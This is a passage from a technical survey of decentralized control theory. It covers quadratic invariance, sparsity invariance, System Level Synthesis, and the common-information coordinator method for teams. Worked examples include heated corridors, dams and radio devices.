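The standard remedy is to search over a different variable,

Q = K(I − GK)⁻¹, which gives back K = Q(I + GQ)⁻¹.

The closed loop becomes P₁₁ + P₁₂QP₂₁, which is affine in Q, so its norm is convex in Q. In the example with one reading, the cost becomes (1 + q)² + q², a parabola with its minimum at q = −1/2, which corresponds to k = −1.

Since u = Q(y − Gu), Q is the controller that acts on the readings after the effects of the team's own actions are subtracted. Ho and Chu made the same subtraction for partially nested teams. If the plant (the system without its controllers) is stable, K stabilises it exactly when Q is stable. For unstable plants, the Youla parametrisation gives a similar change of variable.

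With one central controller, nothing more is needed. A team must also keep K in S, and the set of corresponding Q may be curved. To see when it is not, expand the inverse:

Q = K + KGK + KGKGK + …

Actions affect readings only after a delay, so in discrete time only finitely many terms matter up to any given moment. The term KGK describes an indirect route in which a controller responds to a reading, its action changes another reading, and a controller responds to that.

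S is quadratically invariant under G if KGK lies in S for every K in S. The later terms of the series then lie in S as well. Suppose that L = K(GK)ⁿ is in S. Then K + L is in S, and so is

(K + L)G(K + L) = KGK + LGL + KGL + LGK.

The condition puts KGK and LGL in S, so the remaining sum KGL + LGK is also in S. KGL and LGK both equal K(GK)ⁿ⁺¹, the next term of the series, so that term is in S too. If S contains its limits, Q is in S. The same argument with −G in place of G shows that K is in S whenever Q is.

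The same information constraint therefore applies to Q, and minimising ‖P₁₁ + P₁₂QP₂₁‖ over stable Q in S is a convex problem. For unstable plants, Rotkowitz and Lall needed a starting controller in S that was both stable and stabilising. Mahajan and colleagues describe a later parametrisation by Şerban Sabău and Nuno Martins that removes this requirement.

### Checking the condition by hand

Suppose system 1 affects system 2 but not the other way round, and controller 2 sees both readings while controller 1 sees only its own. Writing matrices row by row, with a semicolon between rows,

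G = [g₁₁ 0; g₂₁ g₂₂],  K = [k₁₁ 0; k₂₁ k₂₂].

Both matrices are lower triangular. Products of lower-triangular matrices are lower triangular, so KGK has a zero in the same place as K and the condition holds.

Now let each system affect the other and let each controller see only its own reading. K is diagonal, with entries k₁ and k₂, and

KGK = [k₁²g₁₁ k₁g₁₂k₂; k₂g₂₁k₁ k₂²g₂₂].

The off-diagonal entries are not zero, so the condition fails, even if only one of g₁₂ and g₂₁ is nonzero. Rotkowitz and Lall proved more generally that when each controller uses only its own readings, quadratic invariance holds only if no system affects another. The chain therefore fails for any amount of leakage.

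Witsenhausen's problem is a small case of this kind. The first action affects the second reading, so G = [0 0; 1 0], and each controller sees one reading. The series for Q stops after two terms:

Q = K + KGK = [k₁ 0; k₁k₂ k₂].

The possible Q are the lower-triangular matrices with q₂₁ = q₁₁q₂₂, which form a curved surface. Both [1 0; 0 0] and [0 0; 0 1] lie on it, but their average, [½ 0; 0 ½], does not. That average corresponds to K = [½ 0; −¼ ½], in which the second controller uses the first one's reading.

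For larger systems with missing links, the condition reduces to a test on patterns of zeros. In *Decentralized Control and Algebraic Approaches*, Rotkowitz summarises it as requiring a direct connection from a reading to a controller wherever there is an indirect one. If controller j sees reading l, its action affects reading i, and controller k sees reading i, then controller k must also see reading l. With 20 readings and 20 controllers, there are 20⁴ = 160,000 combinations, which a computer can check quickly.

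Quadratic invariance also covers constraints unrelated to information structure. An engineer may want a symmetric controller, K = Kᵀ, for a symmetric plant G. KGK is then symmetric, even though GK usually is not, so the search is convex.

### Delays

Let tᵢⱼ be the time a reading from system j takes to reach controller i, and pᵢⱼ the time an action at system j takes to affect reading i. The indirect route from reading l to controller k must not be faster than the direct message:

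tₖᵢ + pᵢⱼ + tⱼₗ ≥ tₖₗ for all i, j, k, l.

If messages take the fastest available route, so that tₖᵢ + tᵢⱼ ≥ tₖⱼ, this simplifies to

pᵢⱼ ≥ tᵢⱼ for all i and j.

Messages must travel at least as fast as influence. The corridor was partially nested under the same condition, when messages kept up with heat. Rotkowitz gives the example of aircraft that disturb one another through the air. Those disturbances travel at the speed of sound, so any faster communication is enough.

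Computation time makes the condition easier to meet. Suppose controller i needs time cᵢ to process a reading after it arrives. The computation delay at the final controller k appears on both sides of the inequality and cancels, but the delay at controller j appears only on the indirect route, because j must finish computing before it acts. The condition becomes pᵢⱼ + cⱼ ≥ tᵢⱼ, where tᵢⱼ is now the transmission delay alone.

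For example, if heat takes one step between two rooms and messages take two, the search is not convex. It becomes convex if both controllers wait one step before using any reading. Waiting makes the problem easier by excluding some controllers from the search, but it cannot improve performance, because controllers that are free to act at once could also choose to wait.

### Necessity and the link with partial nestedness

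*Convexity of Decentralized Controller Synthesis* (Lessard and Lall, 2013) showed that the set of Q can be convex only if it equals S. Leaving aside technical conditions, the argument starts from the fact that K = 0 gives Q = 0. If the set is convex and contains Q, it therefore also contains αQ for every α between 0 and 1. The controller corresponding to αQ is αQ(I + αGQ)⁻¹, which must lie in S. Dividing by α gives Q(I + αGQ)⁻¹, which is also in S and approaches Q as α shrinks to zero, so every Q is in S. Applying this to a small multiple εK and looking at the terms of order ε² shows that KGK is in S, which is quadratic invariance.

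The set of achievable closed loops can be convex even when quadratic invariance fails. Lessard and Lall give an example with three controllers that each see one reading. Two of the readings are identical, and two of the actions have identical effects. Merging the duplicates leaves the lower-triangular system with two controllers, for which the search is convex. Such exceptions require some redundancy in how actions affect the cost or how disturbances reach the readings. The usual LQG assumptions, which include a penalty on every action and noise in every reading, exclude them.

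Rotkowitz proved that quadratic invariance, the convexity condition, is equivalent to partial nestedness, answering a question that Witsenhausen raised in 1968 about local minima among linear policies. One direction of the proof is immediate, because in a partially nested team a controller k that observes the effect of j's action has all of j's information, including reading l. For the other direction, suppose j affects k through a series of intermediate members, and k lacks a reading that j has. Somewhere along the series, a member without the reading must come directly after one that has it, and the pattern test fails at that link.

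Unlike partial nestedness, quadratic invariance allows loops of influence. If the condition holds for a loop, applying the pattern test repeatedly shows that every controller in the loop must have access to all the others' measurements, so the loop behaves like a single controller.

A similar change of variable works for nonlinear policies. In *A Convex Information Relaxation for Constrained Decentralized Control Design Problems*, Lin and Bitar (2017) consider finite-horizon problems in which each controller sees all past readings from certain systems. The set of transformed policies is convex if and only if the team is partially nested. For other teams, Lin and Bitar give the controllers just enough extra readings to make the team partially nested, then compute a lower bound on the cost with those readings. The bound also holds for the original team, so a policy whose cost is close to it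 must be nearly optimal.

### What convexity leaves unsolved

Even when Lin and Bitar's transformed problem is convex, it is intractable if temperatures and heater settings must stay within limits. It is also infinite-dimensional, because its unknowns are arbitrary functions. They make it finite only by relaxing it further, so they get a bound instead of an optimal policy.

A linear controller over an unlimited horizon also has infinitely many unknowns, because each entry of Q has one coefficient for every possible delay. For the average quadratic cost, Rotkowitz and Lall avoid this by stacking the free entries of Q into one long column, which leaves a standard problem with no information constraint. In the 20-room corridor with full sharing at the speed of heat, this column has 400 entries. The closed-loop map from w to z, which depends on the column, has 1,600 entries if z lists 20 temperatures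 and 20 actions and w lists 20 disturbances and 20 sensor noises.

The controllers can also be difficult to run. Wang, Matni and Doyle (2016), in *A System Level Approach to Controller Synthesis*, point out that distributed controllers found this way are more complex than centralised ones. They also identify a basic limitation for strongly connected systems, in which every part can eventually affect every other. If each controller sees its own reading, the pattern test requires it to receive all the others too, at least after a delay. A quadratically invariant structure therefore cannot limit the controllers in a long corridor to readings from nearby rooms.

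### Ordered systems

More efficient solutions exist when influence runs in one direction. On a river, for example, each dam affects those downstream, and dams on separate tributaries do not affect each other. Such a system forms a partially ordered set, or poset. If each controller receives measurements from its own system and everything upstream, K and G have the same pattern of zeros. Products of such matrices keep that pattern, so quadratic invariance holds.

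With two dams, exact water levels x₁ and x₂, and independent disturbances, the optimal solution has a simple form. The upstream controller forms an estimate x̂₂ of the downstream level from its own past readings. The downstream controller knows everything the upstream one knows, so it can compute the same estimate and its error e = x₂ − x̂₂. The optimal actions are

u₁ = F₁₁x₁ + F₁₂x̂₂,  u₂ = F₂₁x₁ + F₂₂x̂₂ + He.

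F contains the gains that a single controller would use for both dams, and H is the gain for the downstream dam on its own. The problem splits this way because the upstream controller can neither observe nor influence e. Two separate Riccati equations give all the gains, and the controllers need to store only x̂₂ in addition.

Parikshit Shah and Pablo Parrilo extended this kind of solution to posets in general. When controllers read their states exactly and disturbances at different systems are independent, each system has one Riccati equation, which covers that system and everything downstream of it. Swigart and Lall's *Optimal Controller Synthesis for Decentralized Systems over Graphs via Spectral Factorization* (2014) also gives explicit formulas, which establish how many state variables the optimal controllers need. Noisy readings make the estimates harder to separate. *Structural Results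 and Explicit Solution for Two-Player LQG Systems* (2013) solves the noisy case for two controllers over a finite horizon.

### Sparsity invariance

If the condition fails, a designer can remove permissions until it holds. *On the Nearest Quadratically Invariant Information Constraint* (2011) looks for the quadratically invariant structure closest to the one given. The loss of permissions can be drastic. In the corridor without messages, heat from every room eventually reaches every other, so the structure passes the pattern test only if no more than one heater operates.

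Furieri and colleagues proposed a less restrictive method called sparsity invariance. For a stable plant, K = YX⁻¹ with Y = Q and X = I + GQ. They require Y to have its nonzero entries within a pattern T and X within a pattern R, and choose the patterns so that YX⁻¹ always fits the permitted pattern S. Representing each pattern by a matrix of zeros and ones, and assuming that R includes the diagonal, the exact condition is

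T ≤ S and TRᵖ⁻¹ ≤ S,

where p is the number of readings and the product counts only which entries are nonzero. The power p − 1 appears because the inverse of a p × p matrix is a combination of its powers up to that order.

Once T is fixed, an algorithm finds the least restrictive R that keeps TRᵖ⁻¹ within T. It starts with every entry of R equal to 1 and sets Rⱼₖ to 0 whenever some controller may use reading j but not reading k. The resulting problem is always convex, and every solution gives a valid stabilising controller. If quadratic invariance holds for S, choosing T = S makes the restriction on X redundant, and the method finds the true optimum.

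Furieri and colleagues give an example with five systems, each affecting itself and all later ones. Only the first two controllers may use reading 1, which breaks quadratic invariance. One way to restore it is to discard reading 1 and leave the first controller idle. Sparsity invariance instead lets both controllers use reading 1 as long as the effects of their responses cancel out in readings 2 to 5, so the later controllers have no effect of reading 1 to account for. They found that this performed better than restoring quadratic invariance.

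The method may find no controller even if one exists, and it may exclude the best one. When each controller sees only its own reading, T is diagonal and the algorithm makes R diagonal too, so X = I + GQ must be diagonal. In Witsenhausen's problem, this happens only if the first controller does nothing. The method therefore misses the best linear pair, which performs slightly better than any pair the method allows. In the corridor without messages, the basic form of the method again permits at most one working heater.

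### System Level Synthesis

Wang and colleagues changed what the designer constrains. Their approach, System Level Synthesis, searches directly over how states and actions respond to disturbances. When the controllers observe the state exactly and x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t) + w(t), let Φₓ[k] and Φᵤ[k] be the responses of the state and the actions k steps after a disturbance. They must satisfy

Φₓ[1] = I,  Φₓ[k+1] = AΦₓ[k] + BΦᵤ[k].

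Any controller that stabilises the system produces stable responses that obey these equations. Wang and colleagues also proved that, for any stable pair that obeys them, the controller K = ΦᵤΦₓ⁻¹ stabilises the system and produces those responses. The equations are linear, so the designer can add any convex constraint on the responses and still have a convex problem. For example, the designer can require a disturbance to stay within two rooms of its origin and disappear after five steps.

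The controllers can use the responses directly, without computing K. They reconstruct each new disturbance by subtracting the predicted effects of earlier ones from the current state, and then act on the reconstructed values:

ŵ(t) = x(t) − Σₖ₌₂ Φₓ[k] ŵ(t+1−k),  u(t) = Σₖ₌₁ Φᵤ[k] ŵ(t+1−k).

If the responses reach only nearby rooms, each controller needs reconstructed disturbances only from nearby rooms.

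Consider a long corridor with exact thermometers, a = 0.6, b = 0.1 and a heating price of r = 1. A disturbance of one degree appears in one room. If it may not spread at all, the heater must cancel it immediately, at a cost of 1 + 1 = 2. Now let it reach the two adjacent rooms and last two steps. The heater leaves a fraction θ of the disturbance, of which 0.6θ stays and 0.1θ enters each neighbouring room, and the three heaters then cancel the rest. The cost is

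1 + (1 − θ)² + 2(0.6² + 2 × 0.1²)θ²,

which has a minimum of about 1.43 at θ ≈ 0.57. A central controller with no restrictions would achieve about 1.32.

Each controller in this design exchanges information only with its neighbours, but K is not sparse. A room's reconstructed disturbance depends on its neighbours' earlier reconstructions, which depend on their own neighbours', so every action eventually depends on readings from the whole corridor. *Localized LQR Optimal Control* (2014) makes the same observation about controllers that exchange actions as well as measurements. The approach avoids the limitation on strongly connected systems by keeping communication local without requiring K to be sparse. Wang and colleagues show that the approach also includes every quadratically invariant problem as a special case.

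In return, controllers have to share more than raw readings. They share reconstructed disturbances when states are measured exactly, and other internal variables when readings are noisy. Furieri and colleagues warn that this could create security risks in safety-critical systems, where each part may be able to rely only on its own sensors.

A localised response may also be impossible. *Separable and Localized System Level Synthesis for Large-Scale Systems* (2017) gives the necessary condition that messages travel faster than disturbances spread. This can be stricter than the delay condition for quadratic invariance, although the messages only need to travel a short distance. In the corridor example, messages that travel at the speed of heat are enough because a heater can act on its room before the heat leaks out.

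In *Spatiotemporal Response Decay for Near-Optimal Distributed LQR via System Level Synthesis*, Zhou and Matias (2026) note that even a stabilisable system may have no exactly localised response. To guarantee one, they assume that local feedback can eliminate any disturbance within a fixed number of steps. The heaters in the example can do this in one step.

System Level Synthesis does not make the search for a controller convex for the original chain. The chain's controllers cannot communicate, so K itself must be diagonal. If the states were measured exactly, ΦᵤΦₓ⁻¹ would have to be diagonal, which is not a convex constraint on the responses. The chain's noisy thermometers add two more responses, from sensor noise to states and to actions, and K is still a nonlinear function of all four.

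## Common information: turning a team into one coordinator

A single controller can replace its history with a belief, but members of a team have different information and so form different beliefs. A belief based only on what everybody knows is the same for every member. In *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing*, Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis (2013) used this fact to build an exact method for finding team-optimal policies for finite teams. The method doesn't require linear dynamics or partial nestedness, and it works even when members gain by signalling.

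### Searching one shared observation at a time

*The Common-Information Approach to Decentralized Stochastic Control* (Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis, 2014) introduces the idea with a team of two members who each act once. Each member sees a shared bit and a private bit, then picks one of two actions. A policy assigns an action to each of the four combinations of bits, so each member has 2⁴ = 16 policies and the team has 16² = 256 policy pairs.

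The team can instead treat the two values of the shared bit as separate problems. Once everyone knows that the shared bit is 0, a member needs only a rule from its private bit to an action, and there are four such rules. The team compares 4 × 4 = 16 pairs of rules for each value of the shared bit, or 32 in all. Solving the two problems separately still minimises the expected cost, because that cost is a sum of two terms, one for each value.

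The saving is larger when the members act twice. Suppose a new shared bit and new private bits arrive before the second action, and each member remembers the bits it saw earlier. The team then has 2⁴⁰ pairs of policies, about a trillion. Working backwards, it compares 256 pairs of second-step rules for each of the 4 combinations of shared bits and each of the 16 pairs of rules it might have used at the first step. That takes 4 × 16 × 256 = 16,384 evaluations, plus 32 for the first step.

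### The coordinator's problem

The general method has four steps:

1. Split what the members know at time t into the common information h(t), which every member has, and the private information pᵢ(t), which is the rest of what member i knows.
2. Imagine a coordinator who sees only h(t). It gives each member a prescription Γᵢ, a function from private information to actions, and member i then takes the action uᵢ = Γᵢ(pᵢ).
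3. Write the coordinator's problem as a POMDP. The hidden state is s = (x, p₁, …, pₘ), the coordinator's action is the list of prescriptions Γ = (Γ₁, …, Γₘ), and its observation is z, the data that become common at the next step.
4. Solve the POMDP and translate the solution back into policies for the members.

The coordinator's belief π is the probability distribution of s given the common information and the earlier prescriptions. Its update has the same form as for any POMDP:

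π′(s′) ∝ Σₛ P(s′, z | s, Γ) π(s).

The probability P(s′, z | s, Γ) comes directly from the model. The hidden state includes everyone's private information, so s and Γ together determine all the actions. These determine the distribution of the next state and readings, and the sharing rules determine which data become common. The dynamic programme is

Vₜ(π) = min over Γ of E[c(x, Γ₁(p₁), …, Γₘ(pₘ)) + Vₜ₊₁(π′) | π, Γ].

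The coordinator does not have to exist, because every member knows h(t) and can compute the belief, solve the same minimisation and read off its own prescription. The members must also break ties in the same way, as Mahajan, Nayyar and Teneketzis note in *Identifying tractable decentralized control problems on the basis of information structure*, a 2008 paper that presents an early version of the method.

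The coordinator can do no better than the team, because the members can carry out any plan of the coordinator's. It can also do no worse, because for any team policies uᵢ = γᵢ(h, pᵢ), it can substitute the current h and give each member i the function γᵢ(h, ·). With the same disturbances and noise, both arrangements produce the same actions and therefore the same cost.

The method needs two conditions on memory. First, information that becomes common must remain common, because a coordinator that forgot old data could not update its belief from the previous one. Second, the rule for what a member keeps in its private memory must not depend on the common information, or the hidden state would need to include the whole common history. If the private information also stays within a fixed finite set, the belief has a fixed size and the method extends to an infinite horizon with discounted costs.

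### Control sharing: two radio devices

In control sharing, each member sees its own part of the system and learns everyone's actions one step late. The two radio devices described earlier are an example. Suppose now that the channel is always free, so a transmission succeeds whenever exactly one device sends.

A device with an empty buffer cannot send, so the coordinator has only two prescriptions to choose from for each device: "send if you have a packet" and "stay silent". Suppose each device has a packet with probability 0.5, a new packet arrives at each with probability 0.3 per step, and two steps remain. The objective is to maximise the number of successful transmissions.

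If only device 1 may send, it succeeds with probability 0.5. Device 1 then has a packet only if a new one arrives, which happens with probability 0.3. Device 2 then has a packet with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.65. It is best to let only device 2 send in the last step, so the expected total is 0.5 + 0.65 = 1.15.

If both may send, exactly one does so with probability 0.5, so the immediate reward is the same. They collide with probability 0.25. After a collision, everyone knows that both have packets, and the coordinator can guarantee a success by letting just one send. If they don't collide, both buffers have emptied, and the team's best expected reward from the last step is 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42. The expected total is 0.5 + 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.42 = 1.065, so taking turns is better.

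Two probabilities, one for each device, are enough to describe the coordinator's belief here once the devices' past buffer states are dropped. Each device remembers all of its past states, so its private information grows at every step. Mahajan (2018), in *Optimal decentralized control of coupled subsystems with control sharing*, shows that a device can ignore them without loss of performance. The devices' histories are independent given the shared actions, so a device's old buffer states give no information about the other device. This independence also lets the coordinator store a separate probability for each device instead of a joint distribution, which for 20 devices means 20 numbers instead of about a million.

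This simplification requires that members affect one another's states only through actions everyone sees. The corridor doesn't meet this condition, because the heat that leaks into a room depends on the neighbouring room's temperature as well as its heater.

When a member has no private information, its prescription is just an action. Nayyar and colleagues' 2014 chapter includes a phone that moves between cells and a network that has to find it when a call arrives. The phone can report its position, but each report carries a penalty, as does searching each cell. The phone has its current location, while the network has only the phone's reports and the results of earlier searches. The coordinator gives the network an order in which to search the cells, and gives the phone a list of cells from which to report. With ten cells, there are 3,628,800 search orders and 1,024 such lists.

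### Delayed sharing

Under n-step delayed sharing, every member learns all the others' readings and actions after n steps. At time t, the common information is all readings and actions up to time t − n, and a member's private information is its own readings and actions since then. Witsenhausen proposed this structure in 1971 as a link between classical structures and those in which members share nothing.

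The common history grows without limit, so researchers looked for a fixed-size summary that would lose nothing. Witsenhausen asserted one without proof, and researchers took four decades to find a correct replacement for use in problems with longer delays.

| Proposal | Summary of the common information | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Witsenhausen, 1971 | Belief about x(t−n+1), the state just after the latest shared actions | Correct for n = 1, false for n > 1 |
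| Kurtaran, 1979 | Belief about x(t−n+1) and all actions since then | Neither proved nor refuted by 2011 |
| Nayyar and colleagues, 2011 | Belief about x(t) and everyone's private information | Proved |
| Nayyar and colleagues, 2011 | Belief about x(t−n+1), together with the last n − 1 prescriptions | Proved |

In 1978, Pravin Varaiya and Jean Walrand refuted Witsenhausen's assertion for delays longer than one step. Suppose, for example, that n = 2 and member 1 based its last action partly on a forecast that the whole team shared at the time. Newer readings have since become common, so the forecast adds nothing to what the team knows about x(t−1). But member 2 does not yet know member 1's last action, and to predict it, member 2 needs the old forecast, which Witsenhausen's summary omits. With a one-step delay, all past actions are common and the problem does not arise.

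In *Optimal Control Strategies in Delayed Sharing Information Structures*, Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis (2011) used the coordinator to resolve the question. Their first summary is the coordinator's belief. The second replaces part of that belief with the prescriptions the members used, after filling in the readings that have since become common. They point out that Kurtaran proved his result only for the last time step and gave an incomplete argument for the others, but they could find neither a full proof nor a counterexample.

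The 2013 paper shortens the first summary by leaving out the members' current readings, since their distribution follows from x(t) and the known sensor noise. For two members with binary readings, this cuts the belief to a quarter of its size.

The same method covers periodic sharing, in which members exchange everything at fixed intervals. An earlier dynamic programme for this case chose all the rules for a whole interval at once. For a three-step interval with binary readings and actions, there are 4 × 16 × 256 = 16,384 combinations per member, or about 268 million for two members. The coordinator chooses the rules one step at a time, so it compares at most 65,536 pairs of rules at once.

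### Beliefs that do not depend on the policies

A belief based on common information is strategy-independent if it is the same under every choice of policies that could have produced that information. A single controller's belief always has the corresponding property, because it depends on the actions taken and not on the rule that selected them.

A team's belief can depend on the policy it has been following. Suppose that a radio device has a packet with probability 0.5, stays silent for one step, and then receives a new packet with probability 0.3 if its buffer is empty. If its policy was to send any packet it had, its buffer must have been empty, so it now has a packet with probability 0.3. If its policy was to stay silent regardless, the probability is 0.65. The common information is the same in both cases, so the belief cannot be computed from it without knowing the policy.

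This makes policy design circular, because the best policy at time t depends on a belief that depends on earlier policies. The coordinator avoids this by treating prescriptions as its actions. Its next belief then depends on the current belief, the prescriptions and the new common data, but not on how it chose the prescriptions.

The minimisation is still harder than it would be with a strategy-independent belief. Under one-step delayed sharing, the next belief depends only on the readings and actions that become common. The future cost is therefore a fixed function of those readings and actions, so each step of the dynamic programme is a static team problem, which Radner's theorem solves for LQG teams. With longer delays, changing a prescription also changes what can be inferred from the shared data, even if every action stays the same. *General Decentralized Stochastic Optimal Control via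 Change of Measure* notes that researchers have successfully applied static team theory to one-step delays but that extending it to arbitrary delays remains a challenge.

Strategy-independent beliefs also help a team that must learn from experience, because the team can use trials under one set of policies to estimate a belief that is valid for another. Running-time and sample bounds built on the coordinator's method use this property.

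The second 2011 summary is nearly strategy-independent. Its belief about x(t−n+1) does not depend on the policies, since the team knows every action up to that point. The summary depends on the policies only through the last n − 1 prescriptions, so older policies do not matter once those prescriptions and the shared data are given. Nayyar and colleagues call this delayed separation. Restricting the members to linear policies does not remove this dependence. *Sufficient statistics for linear control strategies in decentralized systems with partial history* (2014) finds a similar division in that case, between a strategy-independent estimate of the delayed state and a strategy-dependent window of recent coordinated actions.

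### Other ways to divide the problem

The designer's approach gives a dynamic programme for every team, but the designer sees none of the data and so must choose complete policies at each step, covering every possible common history. Suppose the members have received ten shared bits, and each has one private bit and two possible actions. A complete policy for one member at that step has 2¹¹ = 2,048 possible inputs, so there are 2²⁰⁴⁸ such policies. The coordinator has already seen the ten shared bits, so it chooses among only four prescriptions for that member, each mapping the private bit to an action.

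If the members have no private information, the coordinator's belief reduces to the ordinary belief of a single controller. When they have no common information, the coordinator observes nothing and becomes the designer, and it can compute in advance how its belief will change over time. The members' policies may therefore have to change from step to step, even when one fixed rule from beliefs to prescriptions is optimal over an infinite horizon.

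In the person-by-person approach, we fix everyone else's policies and study one member's best response. If the best response has some property whatever the others do, then a team-optimal policy with that property exists. Mahajan uses this to show that the radio devices can ignore their past buffer states. But the approach cannot show that the coordinator's belief is a sufficient summary of the common history, because the belief is sufficient only because the members can all agree to use it. If member 2 uses an arbitrary policy that depends on the whole history, member 1 may need the whole history to predict member 2's actions.

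In *Simplified Dynamic Programming for Decentralized POMDPs with Delayed Sharing Information Patterns*, Charalambous and Stavrou return to the person-by-person view to avoid minimising over functions. They use a change of measure, as in Witsenhausen's static reduction. Each member then tracks a weighted distribution over the state and the others' private information, given everything it knows. This distribution depends on the other members' policies but not on the member's own. Each member's dynamic programme minimises over its own actions.

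When each of two members has three private binary readings and two possible actions, a coordinator compares 65,536 pairs of prescriptions. In Charalambous and Stavrou's method, each member compares only two actions for each of its eight private histories, but the method guarantees only person-by-person optimality. Each member's equations also contain the others' optimal policies, so the team has to solve all the equations together. The resulting policies still depend on the full common history, which keeps growing.

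### What the coordinator costs

A member with d private binary readings can face 2^d situations, so with two actions it has 2^(2^d) possible prescriptions. Its own past actions don't increase this number, because it can work them out from its readings and the earlier prescriptions. At d = 3, one member has 256 prescriptions and two members have 65,536 pairs. At d = 5, one member has about 4.3 billion and two have about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ pairs. The coordinator has to minimise over these at every belief it might reach.

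Standard POMDP algorithms can help, because the coordinator's value functions are piecewise linear and concave, as in any finite POMDP with costs. But according to the 2008 paper, the larger numbers of states and actions limit these algorithms to much smaller teams than the size of an ordinary POMDP would suggest. The method is consistent with the NEXP-completeness of Dec-POMDPs, since the coordinator's problem can be exponentially larger than the team's original description.

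Suppose each thermometer in the corridor reports only "warm" or "cold", each heater is either on or off, and the controllers pass on everything they know at one room per step. A reading becomes common only when it has reached the farthest controller. In a corridor of m rooms, this takes max(k − 1, m − k) steps for a reading from room k. Controller i receives the reading after |i − k| steps and holds it as private information until it becomes common. The number of private readings controller i holds is therefore the sum of max(k − 1, m − k) − |i − k| over all rooms k.

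| Rooms | Private readings at an end | Private readings in the middle | Joint prescriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | no middle room | 16 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 65,536 |
| 4 | 4 | 6 | about 1.5 × 10⁴⁸ |
| 20 | 100 | 190 | more than 2^(2¹⁹⁰) |

For an even number of rooms, a controller at the end of the corridor has m²/4 private readings. This number grows quadratically because a longer corridor has more rooms to report on and its messages take longer to reach everyone. The number of prescriptions grows doubly exponentially with the number of private readings.

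For very short corridors, the method can succeed even when partial nestedness does not hold. With two rooms and messages that take two steps, each controller has two private readings and 16 prescriptions, so the coordinator finds the team optimum by comparing only 256 pairs at each belief. With 20 rooms and the same message speed, a controller at the end of the corridor has 200 private readings.

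In the original chain, the controllers send no messages and their private information grows at every step, even with two rooms. Making them forget old readings would limit how much private information they hold. The coordinator could then find the best policies for controllers with that limited memory, but these might perform worse than the best policies with full memory.

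## Short memory and enough sharing: when good policies can be computed and learned

The coordinator's dynamic programme finds the best policies for a finite team, but the number of situations it must cover can multiply at every step. *Partially Observable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Information Sharing* (Liu and Zhang, 2023) gives a lower bound on this growth. Let O and A be the numbers of joint observations and joint actions. If every member remembers everything it has observed and done, the number of possible common histories at step h, times the number of possible private ones, is at least (OA)^(h−1). For two members with binary observations and actions, OA is 16, so the product reaches about 10¹² at step 11. Sharing more information reduces the number of private histories but increases the number of common ones, so the lower bound on their product still holds.

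A team can avoid this growth only by discarding old information, and it can do that with little loss of performance only if recent observations make the old ones nearly redundant. Researchers first worked out when this happens for a single controller.

### The observability constant

A controller with belief b expects to observe o with probability q_b(o) = Σₛ P(o | s) b(s). The observability constant γ is the largest number for which

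Σₒ |q_b(o) − q_b′(o)| ≥ γ Σₛ |b(s) − b′(s)|

holds for every pair of beliefs b and b′. (Without a subscript, γ has nothing to do with the policies γᵢ.) A thermometer that tells warm from cold correctly 90 per cent of the time has γ = 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, and one that is no better than a coin toss has γ = 0.

For γ to be positive, observations must distinguish every two beliefs, not only every two states. Suppose the state consists of two bits, and a sensor picks one of them at random and reports which bit it picked and its value. Any two states then produce different distributions of reports. But if each bit is a fair coin toss, the reports have the same distribution whether the bits always agree or always disagree. The controller cannot tell these two beliefs apart, so γ = 0. Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi (2022), in *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time*, prove that planning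 can take exponential time when observations distinguish every two states but not every two beliefs. Their proof assumes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard conjecture that certain logical puzzles take exponential time to solve.

A positive γ also requires at least as many observations as states. If two rooms have ten temperature levels each and their thermometers show only "warm" or "cold", there are 4 joint observations for 100 states, so γ = 0.

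### How a belief forgets its starting point

Suppose two controllers watch the same room through the 90 per cent thermometer. One starts by believing that the room is warm with probability 0.5, the other with probability 0.01. If the next four readings are all "warm", the controllers' probabilities rise to 0.9998 and 0.985, so they now almost agree.

Relative entropy, a measure of how far a wrong belief b′ is from the correct belief b, explains why this happens in general. Each observation lowers the expected relative entropy between the beliefs by the relative entropy between their predicted distributions over observations. That reduction is at least half the squared distance between the predictions, and so at least (γ²/2)(Σₛ |b(s) − b′(s)|)². The state's next transition cannot increase the relative entropy. If b′ starts out uniform over S states, the relative entropy starts at no more than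 log S, so the beliefs cannot stay far apart for long.

This argument shows only that the distance shrinks polynomially, the rate known from the 2007 work by Eyal Even-Dar, Sham Kakade and Yishay Mansour that introduced the constant. Golowich and colleagues proved that the forgetting is exponential. After t steps, the expected distance between the correct belief and one that started out uniform is at most

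(1 − γ⁴)ᵗ S.

The bound holds for any transitions and any policy. The filter stability that Jordan and Kamgarpour assume is more demanding. It requires the distance to shrink after every possible observation, not just on average, and it depends on how well the transitions mix the states. Engineers can often improve a system's sensors but can seldom change how the system behaves.

### From window length to running time

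Since old information hardly affects the belief, a controller can keep only the last L observations and actions. It starts from a uniform belief at the beginning of this window and updates from there. Setting (1 − γ⁴)ᴸ S equal to the error it can tolerate gives the length of the window. For ten states and an expected distance of at most 0.01, the bound gives these lengths:

| Observability constant | Sufficient window |
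|---|---|
| 0.8 | 14 steps |
| 0.5 | 108 steps |
| 0.1 | about 69,000 steps |

For small γ, Golowich and colleagues give an alternative bound that grows with 1/γ² instead of 1/γ⁴, but with the square of the logarithm of the accuracy.

There are about (OA)ᴸ windows. A dynamic programme that treats each window as a state therefore finds a policy within ε of the optimum in time

H(OA)^(C log(SH/ε)/γ⁴),

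where H is the horizon and C is a constant. Doubling the horizon adds a fixed number of steps to the window, whereas it doubles the length of a full history. With O and A fixed, the running time is a polynomial in H and 1/ε, although the power may be very high. It is only quasi-polynomial in general because O must be at least S, which puts a power of roughly S^(log S) into the bound. For 1,000 states, S^(log₂ S) is about 10³⁰, compared with 10³⁰¹ for 2^S.

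A substantially faster algorithm is unlikely to exist. Under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, no algorithm runs in polynomial time even when γ is constant, and the exponent must grow at least in proportion to 1/γ.

### Which sharing patterns carry this over to teams

Liu and Zhang apply the idea to the coordinator by shortening the common information and leaving the private information intact. They require a positive observability constant only for the members' joint observation, so an individual member may observe very little.

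Neither informative observations nor sharing is enough alone. If members share everything but observe nothing useful, the team is an arbitrary POMDP and its problem is PSPACE-hard. If the joint observation is informative but members share nothing, the useful readings may go to a member who cannot use them, and Liu and Zhang prove that finding even an approximate equilibrium is still PSPACE-hard. The problem of the tiling team from 2002 is NEXP-complete even though γ = 1.

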